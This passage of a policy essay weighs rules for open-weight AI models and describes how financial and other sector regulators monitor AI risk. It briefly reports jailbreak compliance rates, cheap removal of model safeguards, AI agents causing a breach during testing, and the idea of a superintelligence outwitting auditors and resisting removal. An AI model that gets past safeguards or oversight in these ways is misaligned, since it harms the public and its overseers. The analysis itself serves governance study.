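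American controls would also not affect the leading open models, because Chinese companies make them. China could restrict these models itself and has proposed new export controls on AI, but Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop the outflow, not that it has decided to.

### Licensing and the encryption precedent

A licensing system would require a developer to get permission before publishing weights. In the United States, that raises the question of whether the First Amendment protects weights as speech. Both sides cite the government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s.

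The US government classified strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, learned that he would have to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence before he could publish an encryption program online. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list in 1996. An appeals panel held in 1999 that the limits on publishing were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing. Regulators then loosened the rules again, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling, according to the news outlet SAN.

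Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments can badly misjudge a new technology. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals, but it became the basis of online banking and shopping. They acknowledge that the historical evidence is mixed, since dynamite bombings led Americans to accept wider government surveillance.

The comparison with encryption is imperfect because encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, whereas a model that can break into computers may harm people who never agreed to the risk. Encryption was also much harder to contain before publication. Protesters could print an algorithm on a T-shirt, but only an organisation with a great many chips can train a frontier model. Controlling model weights before release is therefore more practical, though anyone can copy them once they are public.

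It is just as uncertain whether the First Amendment protects the distribution of model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly work as instructions for a machine. Another essay in Lawfare replies that language models are models of human expression and have a clear claim to strong protection. No court has settled the question, and a lawsuit over the June order didn't test it because the suit relied on narrower arguments about export law.

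*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. These protections might resemble the rules the Supreme Court set for film censors in 1965, which required them to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge. Such rules would make it hard for an agency to hold back a model indefinitely on a vague suspicion, but they would also limit the agency's time for difficult tests.

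### Tested releases in exchange for a safe harbour

The leading American developers want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security threats, including the theft of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this exemption only to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once independent evaluators have tested them.

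The aim is to give users an alternative to Chinese models, some of which are much easier to manipulate. In a 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. Openness alone does not explain the difference in security, since OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

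Resistance to hijacking protects honest users, who have no reason to remove it. It does little against someone who downloads a model to misuse it, because that person can retrain the model. Evaluators would therefore need to measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed. The Manhattan Institute accepts that few models would be both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. A company could also decline the bargain and release whatever it liked.

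### Procurement bans

Three orders already bar DeepSeek's products from federal procurement, and the civilian order, published on 20 October 2026, also covers products developed with DeepSeek's models, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Civilian agencies can request an exception for a compelling reason, such as needing a banned product for essential work, as CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports. The chairmen of the two House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and to remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

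These measures mostly address spying and dependence on China. They might make an agency or power company safer, but they don't stop a terrorist group from downloading the same model. They are also hard to enforce, because a supplier can adapt and rename a model before building it into a product. The Trump administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure wouldn't restrict anyone, and regulators in each sector could use it to see which companies depended on the same model.

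### An outright ban

Opponents of a ban include much of the software industry. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its members have an interest in cheap AI, just as the makers of closed models have an interest in less competition.

An American ban on open models would stop companies from hosting them or building them into products, but criminals could keep running their copies and other countries could keep publishing new models. A Just Security essay warns that a ban covering only American releases could push users abroad toward Chinese models. The international ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is more promising because it would cover only models with the skills of an expert virologist. But it would have to take effect before anyone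 published such a model, and China would have to enforce it.

Opponents of a ban on open models can still support rules for them. An essay in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. That seems right, particularly for tests before release, because a developer cannot correct a mistake afterward. In August, however, the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary review of advanced models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

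### Releases that nobody can reverse

Supporters of open models do not deny that releases are permanent, and an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that modified versions are hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Uren opposes a ban but expects people to misuse such models for the kind of hacking that Hugging Face suffered.

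The committee also cites breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If so, open models are already helping criminals. The reports do not establish whether the attacker could have done as much with a closed model or older software, which is the comparison the marginal-risk test requires.

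Closed models are not perfectly secure either. Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers, as Bernardi and colleagues note. Even so, a government can reverse a decision to delay a release but not a decision to permit one. This favours waiting to publish models until defenders have had a chance to use them, rather than publishing them immediately or never.

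Open models also make sector monitoring harder. The House committees found that much of the American economy's use of Chinese models is hard to track, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that proprietary models might be easier to monitor. A financial regulator can ask banks which models they run, but it has no similar way to find out which models attackers use.

### Does resilience help against loss of control?

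Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They argue that companies would test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never get control of a factory. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and they expect defences against human attackers to also work against misbehaving AI.

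The Hugging Face breach gives some support to each side. Testing the agents before trusting them did not prevent the harm, because the agents caused it during the test. But Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself, which is what downstream defence should achieve.

Resilience can also help if people lose control of AI gradually. Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automation in high-stakes work until systems have proved trustworthy, requiring human approval for some decisions, and removing AI from roles in which it does harm. These measures depend on people still having the authority to enforce them. A superintelligence that could outwit its operators might also get past the email filters, auditors and backup systems, and no regulator could remove it if it resisted.

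Most of the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor list, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. But they concede that encouraging open releases and dividing authority among many regulators might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing these two policies cautiously and being ready to change course. If a government came to fear a superintelligence, it could quickly put a single regulator in charge, but it could not recall model weights that developers had already published.

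## How sector regulators monitor AI risk today

Kasirzadeh modeled sector monitoring on financial regulation. Banks have long had to give supervisors detailed information about their business. Since the 2008 financial crisis, governments have also made some public bodies responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole. These bodies now monitor AI too, so finance is the best place to see how sector monitoring works in practice.

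### Risk to the whole system

A supervisor can check every bank separately and still miss a risk they share. Suppose 30 banks use the same AI model to detect fraud, and each has passed inspection with a sensible plan to switch to another supplier if the model fails. If it fails at all 30 at the same time, the other supplier may be unable to take on so many customers, and payments could stop.

Claudia Buch, who chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), similarly said in November 2026 that a bank planning to raise fresh capital in a crisis might be unable to do so if many banks try at once, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026).

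Supervisors who monitor the whole financial system look for shared suppliers, similar behaviour and connections through which one failure could cause others. Four bodies have done much of the recent work on AI, and they differ greatly in what they can require banks to do.

| Body | What it watches | What it can require of a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Finance worldwide, through its member authorities | Nothing |
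| European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) | The EU's whole financial system | Nothing directly, but it can issue warnings and recommendations to authorities |
| ECB | About 110 of the euro area's largest banks | Information, inspections and corrective measures |
| Bank of England | British banks and insurers, and the stability of the British system | Information, inspections and corrective measures |

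### What supervisors know about AI in finance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. According to its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a large majority collected some data on how financial firms use AI, mostly through occasional voluntary surveys. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often.

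The answers are also hard to compare. Some authorities use the EU's definition of AI, some use their own and a few have none. If two banks buy a model and modify it, one may report it as a supplier's model and the other as its own, although both depend on the same supplier.

Counting the banks that use AI is not enough to assess risk, because a chatbot that drafts emails matters much less than a model that approves payments. The Financial Stability Board therefore suggested indicators for particular dangers, some of which measure the danger directly and others indirectly.

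| Danger | One suggested indicator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on shared suppliers | Number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier | Authorities mostly rely on firms' own judgement of what is critical |
| Markets moving together | Number of firms using each popular model | No direct measure exists yet |
| Cyberattacks | Number of AI-related attacks on financial firms | General incident reports may not show whether AI played a part |
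| Faulty models | Number of problems supervisors find in firms' AI models | Supervisors find complex models hard to understand |

Proxies can be easy to collect but hard to interpret. Over ten years, the largest American banks filed more than 1,400 patent applications related to AI. The filings show that the banks are investing in the technology, but not whether their payments would stop if a model failed.

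Researchers have used ChatGPT outages to test whether traders rely on it. A working paper cited by the FSB found that trading volumes and price swings changed during outages. But the FSB found little evidence so far that AI makes markets move together, and few of its members collect any data on this. It is also unclear whether any of these indicators would give warning of a crisis.

Supervisors have made the most progress on shared suppliers, because they already had rules on outsourcing. Some of the best public data come from surveys by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers provided 17% of the AI uses that firms reported in 2022 and 33% in 2024. The three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18%.

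Those figures show growing concentration, but firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses supplied by outside companies as highly important to their business. The failure of a leading supplier in 2024 would therefore probably have caused only minor disruption at most firms. AI has since become nearly universal in large banks. More than 90% of those the ECB supervises use AI tools and 85% use generative AI, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). These figures don't measure how many of the banks could operate without AI.

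The FSB's members also had trouble monitoring AI suppliers that financial regulators do not supervise. They generally survey banks, not suppliers, and there is little sign that authorities have studied in depth how easily a bank could switch suppliers. The EU has partly closed this gap with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which lets financial authorities oversee technology companies that many banks depend on. In November 2025 they named 19 such companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The list did not include any specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

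The FSB left out the long-term effects of AI on the economy, market structure and energy use because it considered their consequences for financial stability unclear. That limit is reasonable for a financial body, but it means the FSB's indicators would miss the mass unemployment and inequality in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario.

### The warnings of summer 2026

By the summer of 2026, supervisors worried most that frontier models could help attackers break into many banks at once. The ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, and announced the change in *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

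The ESRB's formal warning, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), explains how an improvement in AI could endanger the whole financial system. In the past, researchers who found a serious software flaw usually gave the manufacturer about 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Attackers then needed days or weeks to turn the flaw into a working attack. Frontier models can build one in minutes or hours, and they are likely to find many more flaws.

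Banks normally test each software fix before installing it, since a bad one can cause an outage. If dozens of urgent fixes arrive together, a bank has to choose between installing them without proper tests and leaving itself open to attack while it tests them. Banks that run the same software would face this choice at the same time. Even a well-protected bank could suffer if a weaker one it trades with went offline.

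The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) relies partly on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the test on average, while the newest ones could finish it.

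This is good evidence that the models have become more capable, but a simulation doesn't show how often criminals will succeed against a real bank. The ESRB acknowledged that data on real use were limited, and it described three possible crises without estimating how likely they were. Its "severe" rating is therefore a judgement about possible harm rather than a measure of past damage.

The ESRB cannot give orders to banks, and it issued only a "warning of a general nature". It asked authorities to consider the danger in their supervision and promised to reassess it every quarter. The EU's financial supervisory authorities backed the warning and urged firms to adapt their defences, according to GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks*.

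European supervisors may also have to monitor models that their banks cannot use. Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to its most capable cyber model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. American export controls imposed in June had effectively stopped the programme by the time the ESRB published its analysis in July. The ESRB concluded that European banks could not rely on getting early access to future models.

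PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* notes that the Bank of England published its own report on frontier models and banks' cyber defences on the same day as the ESRB. In May, the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury had warned in a joint statement that current models might exceed skilled practitioners at some cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. Unlike the ESRB, the Bank directly supervises firms and can order them to act on its warnings.

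Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, then raised the issue with the G20's finance ministers. In a letter the FSB (2026) published on 31 August, he called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI. He was particularly worried about dependence on a few suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

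Bailey described a second way AI could harm the financial system. Investors have borrowed more to buy shares while optimism about AI has pushed prices up, so a fall in prices could be larger and spread further. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning, and a supervisor would look for it in data on debt and share prices rather than in tests of models.

The FSB itself has no power to act on either danger. It said it was considering what steps it could take within its mandate, and Bailey urged governments to support the safe release of models. The FSB has produced 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. They are not an international standard, and the FSB did not write them specifically for frontier models, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*.

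### The ECB's demand for action plans

The ECB went further than the other three bodies. On 7 July, in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told the chief executives of all the banks the ECB supervises directly to submit an action plan by 31 October. Each plan had to include concrete measures, a timetable, the resources the bank would commit and the people responsible. Buch wanted banks to find and fix flaws faster, improve their monitoring for intruders and check that their suppliers could keep up. Longer-term work included replacing outdated systems and practising recovery from an attack.

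The ECB team responsible for each bank discusses the bank's plan with it and follows its progress, which is ordinary supervision of one firm. The ECB also compares all the plans to find common problems, and will share its conclusions with the banks. This comparison could reveal a danger that no single bank can see, such as most of the plans relying on the same few security companies in an emergency.

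Buch postponed the ECB's annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up banks' technology staff for this work. That was probably sensible, since the people who fill in the questionnaire may be the same ones who fix flaws. But it delayed one of the ECB's regular sources of information in a year when the ECB believed the danger was growing.

By 9 November the ECB was assessing the plans. On 1 December Buch told the European Parliament that the ECB would share good practices once it had reviewed the plans (Canepa and Lauer, 2026, *EZB-Aufseherin Buch warnt vor späteren Folgen des Iran-Kriegs für Banken*). She said attacks on euro-area banks had increased markedly over the past year and become faster and more intense, but the measures banks needed to take had hardly changed.

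It is too early to tell whether the plans have made banks safer. In its latest yearly review, the ECB found that 92% of banks had deficiencies in cybersecurity, the management of suppliers or other IT controls. The ECB intends to follow up with inspections, simulated break-ins and further analysis of AI-driven threats, Europa Press reported.

Malicious acts accounted for a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and most of those acts had little effect, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). About a fifth of incidents began at outside suppliers. These figures suggest that a supervisor preoccupied with AI-equipped hackers might neglect ordinary failures at suppliers, which could spread through the same connections as an attack. They do not refute the ESRB's warning, which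 was about attacks that could come.

The share of incidents involving suppliers depends on what supervisors count. According to Politis' *ΕΚΤ*, a Greek-language account of Buch's hearing, about 40% of the disruptions that banks report under DORA are linked to outside suppliers. This figure is twice as high, perhaps because an incident can be linked to a supplier without having begun there.

The ECB can measure financial exposure to AI more precisely because euro-area banks already report their corporate loans individually. It estimated that they had about €62 billion committed to AI-related firms in mid-2026, or 1.2% of their corporate exposure, though this leaves out indirect lending and some data centres. Supervisors have no equally detailed data on the AI models that banks use, because no comparable reporting system existed before AI became a concern.

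### Health care, energy and elections

Other sectors also had reporting rules before AI arrived. In the United States, the maker of a medical device must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have similar but narrower duties. These rules cover AI software that the FDA regulates as a device, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans, but usually not a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults.

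People also report a device only if they suspect it. If an AI program misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later without anyone connecting the delay to the software. The FDA cautions that its reports cannot show how often a device fails, because many failures go unreported and the reports do not include how many people used the device safely.

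American electric utilities must report major disturbances and suspected cyberattacks to the Department of Energy. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory standards for the power grid, investigates unusual events. In one investigation, it found a danger that had built up from many separate decisions.

In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage drops. Dozens of data centres switched to backup generators to protect their equipment, and within seconds the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. Grid operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. Each data centre's operator had a good reason to disconnect, but none had considered what would happen if the others did the same.

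Testing an AI model could not have revealed this problem, and a supervisor of frontier developers would have had little reason to look for it. NERC found it because it had the authority to investigate and engineers who understood the grid. This supports Kasirzadeh's argument for monitors who know their own sector, though the grid coped, the data centres did not serve only AI, and the case concerns AI's demand for electricity rather than the behaviour of AI systems.

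Monitoring is much weaker for elections. No federal agency in the United States requires campaigns or social media companies to report AI-made forgeries. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write special rules for AI in campaign advertising, and said its existing ban on fraudulent impersonation applied whatever technology a campaign used. Until early 2025 the federal government funded a centre through which local election offices shared warnings about cyberattacks. Most counts of political forgeries come from journalists and academics.

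Although a power company has to report a blackout, nobody has to report that voters have stopped believing official announcements. This gap is a problem because public distrust plays a part in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

### Collections of AI incidents

Two public collections of AI incidents try to cover every sector. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses software to search news stories worldwide and group those about the same event. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, lets anyone submit a report, and its editors review each one before adding it. Much of its material also comes from the news.

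These collections are useful for finding examples, and the FSB lists the OECD's monitor as a possible source on AI-related cyberattacks. But they mainly record what journalists notice, so both will probably include a fatal self-driving car crash but miss a faulty credit model that a bank quietly corrects. They are also more likely to miss harm in countries with few reporters, or harm reported in languages the collectors do not follow well.

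Near misses are especially likely to go unrecorded. OpenAI's internal alarm would have been most useful before the Hugging Face breach, but a collection based on public reports could not have included it then.

Changes in the totals are hard to interpret for similar reasons. If a database contains twice as many incidents as a year earlier, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may have used it, or editors may have become more interested in stories about it. To distinguish these explanations, an analyst would need to know how much people used AI and what share of incidents became public.

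Figures from financial officials have the same problem. Christodoulos Patsalides, governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus, counted around 800 publicly disclosed cyberattacks in 2025 that had a political dimension or targeted critical infrastructure, twice as many as in 2022. In the euro area the number rose sixfold, to nearly 200, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026). Attacks may well have increased that much, but better detection or more willingness to disclose them would also raise the count.

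Compulsory reporting avoids some of these biases because the law requires companies to report qualifying incidents. Companies can still miss an incident or decide that it is not serious enough to report. Regulators also keep many reports confidential, which may encourage honesty but makes it harder for monitors in other sectors to learn from them.

### Does anyone combine the findings?

In European finance, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) brings together central banks and the supervisors of banks, insurers and markets to look for risks that pass between these parts of the financial system. It recognises that finance is closely connected to other sectors, and it wants AI developers, software companies and security firms to help respond to these risks. But it has no mandate over hospitals, power grids or elections.

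Europe monitors cybersecurity across many sectors. Under the NIS2 directive, hospitals, energy companies and many other essential services must report serious disruptions of their computer systems to national authorities, which send summaries to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, every three months. An analyst there could notice that attackers were exploiting the same flaw in hospitals and power companies. Mass unemployment or widespread forged videos would not normally count as an incident under the directive, however damaging.

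The OECD's monitor covers more kinds of harm, but it records events separately and does not estimate how one might worsen another. None of these bodies is responsible for the most important task in Kasirzadeh's proposal, which is to work out how a weakness in one sector would affect a crisis in another.

So far, how closely regulators monitor an AI risk has depended more on existing law than on the size of the danger. The ECB could demand plans from every large bank in under four months because it already supervised them and could punish those that refused. No agency has similar powers over the spread of political forgeries, and an agency that wanted to track public trust would first have to decide what to measure.

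## Whether accumulating risk can be measured

Monitors can warn of accumulating risk only if something they can observe changes as the risk builds up. Regulators' current indicators mostly count suppliers or incidents within one sector. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful because tracking the combined effect of many small disruptions may be "impractical or impossible".

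She replies that the complexity is an advantage. Someone who accepts that harms interact will look for links between sectors and can design monitoring around them. The paperclip maximiser is a simpler model, but it leaves out most of the ways AI affects society. She proposes that monitors track critical thresholds, measure how effects compound and look for early signs of instability. She grants that this monitoring still needs a lot of development.

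This argument supports wanting the measurements more than expecting to get them, since a more realistic model usually has more parts to measure. Kasirzadeh lists what to consider when setting thresholds, such as likelihood and impact, past trends in AI and the views of experts from several fields, but she gives no values and leaves that task to later work. She also offers no formal model. In a footnote she says it is still uncertain how different feedback loops interact, and that researchers would have to test any model of them against history and experiments.

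A formal model can also mislead through what it omits. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives the example of a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI systems improve themselves, leading to runaway technological progress. The model assumes no outside disruption except limited resources, so it cannot show whether new laws or public resistance would slow the process.

### A risk that no single regulator can see

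One kind of accumulation is easy to describe mathematically. Suppose ten sectors each have a 2% chance per year of a severe disruption, and the disruptions are independent. The chance that three or more sectors fail in the same year is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10(0.02)(0.98⁹) − 45(0.02²)(0.98⁸) ≈ 0.0009,

or about 0.09%. That is less than once in a thousand years.

Now suppose all ten sectors rely on one AI provider, which has a 1% chance per year of failing everywhere at once. The provider accounts for half of each sector's risk, and the other half remains independent. Each regulator still sees a 2% risk, but three or more sectors now fail together in about 1% of years, and in nearly all of those years all ten fail.

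| | Independent sectors | Shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of disruption in any one sector | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of sectors disrupted per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Years with at least one disruption | 18% | 11% |
| Years with three or more disruptions | 0.09% | 1% |

The shared provider makes society look calmer, because disruptions happen at the same time and more years have none. Adding up the ten regulators' estimates would not reveal the danger. Past experience probably wouldn't either, since the provider has an 82% chance of getting through any 20-year period without a failure.

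The numbers are invented, and in a real failure some sectors would have backups. Even so, the example suggests that part of Kasirzadeh's problem is manageable. Finding this risk requires a list of who depends on the provider, but no theory of how civilisations collapse. Such a list would not help with the less tangible links in her 2040 scenario, such as public distrust hampering the response to a blackout.

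### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Regulators might try to reduce a shared risk by encouraging firms to use different AI providers. This helps only if the providers' models fail in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they do, using more than 350 models.

The researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a set of test results from Stanford, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public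 connection between them.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. A sector could therefore lose diversity just because its firms all upgraded to better models.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market where each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. The firms were all filling the same job, so some of these people may have been poor candidates for any of them. In a further simulation, firms hired the best people when each used one of the latest models, even though those models were more alike than a random selection of models. An employer therefore has little reason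 to pick a weaker model for the sake of diversity.

Some of the agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. A hard question with a tempting wrong answer could catch many models that have nothing else in common. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on data from the same two sources. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) They used a formula from psychological testing:

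Probability that model *j* answers item *i* correctly = Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *d* reflects how easy or hard the item is, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. Agreement beyond what the formula predicts counts as a sign of "monoculture", meaning that the models are too alike. Accounting for difficulty reduced the excess agreement substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

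However, the formula estimates a question's difficulty only from how the models perform on it. If every model has the same blind spot, the formula rates the affected questions as hard, and the results don't show the shared flaw. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement among OpenAI's models when they analysed them alone, but it appeared as they added other companies' models for comparison. They conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it exists. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible formula can explain away any pattern of agreement. They are more confident about the Hugging Face data, which cover a wider range of developers. In those data, the models grouped more closely by developer than by the subjects they were good at, which the researchers take as evidence of some monoculture.

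The cause of a shared error matters less to a regulator than to a researcher. If the models at ten banks all miss a new kind of fraud, the banks lose money together whether the fraud was unusually hard to spot or the models had a common flaw. The cause still affects the remedy, because using several suppliers helps when only some models have the flaw, but not when the problem is too hard for all of them.

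According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is, so an audit should compare how the models behave and check that comparison against the kind of failure that matters. Exam questions are a poor substitute for such failures. They give no information about outages, for example, and two models that make very different mistakes could still go offline together if they run in the same data centre.

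### Harm from systems that interact

Researchers know even less about what happens when AI systems affect one another. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, say that work on the subject is only beginning. Their study, for the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, develops two scenarios. In an electricity network, AI agents that trade power might follow one another and make prices swing, or keep prices high without agreeing to. In a welfare system, agents might end up scoring citizens although nobody designed them to.

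Monitors can use the scenarios to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how often it happens. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) face a similar difficulty in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which examines environmental harm that spreads between sectors. They trace this harm from underlying conditions, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, through mechanisms that amplify it, to the resulting damage. One such mechanism is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of something. Their case studies on farming, oil and gas, and waste draw on six expert interviews in total.

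Schön and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot quantify the harm precisely, partly because companies disclose so little. They still want developers to complete a standardised assessment of systemic risk before releasing a model. This rule could force companies to disclose more, but regulators would struggle to judge the assessments until someone worked out how to measure the risk.

### Measuring society's capacity to cope

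Another option is to measure how well society could withstand harm instead of adding up the harms. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods that governments already use to prepare for natural disasters and other shocks, and sorts indicators into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | Example for cyberattacks | Example for chemical or biological attacks |
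|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm | Reliance on digital services | Hospital beds per person |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering right after a shock | How widely organisations install software fixes | Stockpiles of medical supplies |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the risk over the medium and long term | Training of future security staff | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

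The researchers tried the framework on Australia, using public data. Some results were easy to interpret, such as Australia having 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Other results conflicted. An international index placed Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of the country's government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Where direct data were missing, the researchers used rough substitutes, such as the number of software developers on GitHub in place of the number of security professionals.

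Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the data existed for Australia, but did not give the country a score. They could not say whether Australia was well enough prepared because they had neither a definition of adequate resilience nor comparable results for other countries. Nobody has yet shown that a country with better indicators would fare better in an AI-related crisis.

The framework is also limited to cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Its designers considered including loss of control over AI but found the necessary definitions were not ready. They suggest that later versions could cover excessive reliance on AI and failures in financial markets, which are closer to Kasirzadeh's concerns.

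A single assessment cannot show accumulation, because her hypothesis is that resilience declines over time. If a government repeated the same assessment every year and found that coping capacity was falling as AI use grew, it would have some of the most direct evidence yet for her view, though it would still have to show that AI caused the decline.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

Kasirzadeh's idea of a critical threshold comes partly from research on ecosystems and the climate. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) suggested that many kinds of system, including financial markets, may show similar signs as they approach a tipping point. If societies did too, monitors could look for those signs without fully understanding how AI might cause a collapse.

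The most important sign is slower recovery. After a storm stirs up a healthy lake, the water soon clears. A lake that is close to turning permanently murky takes longer to clear. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) give the recovery time near a stable state as

τ = 1 / |λ|

where λ measures how strongly the system returns to normal. It is negative in a stable system and approaches zero near the tipping point, so the recovery time keeps growing. If λ changed from −0.5 to −0.1 per month, for example, the time a disturbance takes to shrink to a little over a third of its size would rise from two months to ten.

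Slow recovery shows up in ordinary records. Because disturbances last longer, each month's measurement is more like the previous one. The disturbances also accumulate, which makes the measurements vary more widely. In the simplest version of the model, the same change in λ would raise the correlation between consecutive months from about 0.61 to 0.90.

These signals have a mixed record. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed two decades of research and found that most signals performed well in the majority of case studies. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O’Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reported much worse results from long records of plankton in nine lakes. Only four of the 18 plankton records showed the kind of transition the theory describes. Most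 signals did no better than chance, even though the researchers had prepared the data in the way most likely to make the signals work.

The difference may partly reflect which cases researchers choose. A study of a famous collapse can show whether a signal came before it, but not how often the same signal appears without a collapse. O'Brien and colleagues included lakes that had stayed stable, and a monitoring agency would likewise have to watch many institutions in no danger.

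Warning signals can also appear without a tipping point, or fail to appear before one. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always produce warning signals although they have no critical transition. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) cites earlier work showing that some sudden transitions may come without warning. This can happen when an outside shock pushes a system into a different state, or when conditions change faster than the system can adjust.

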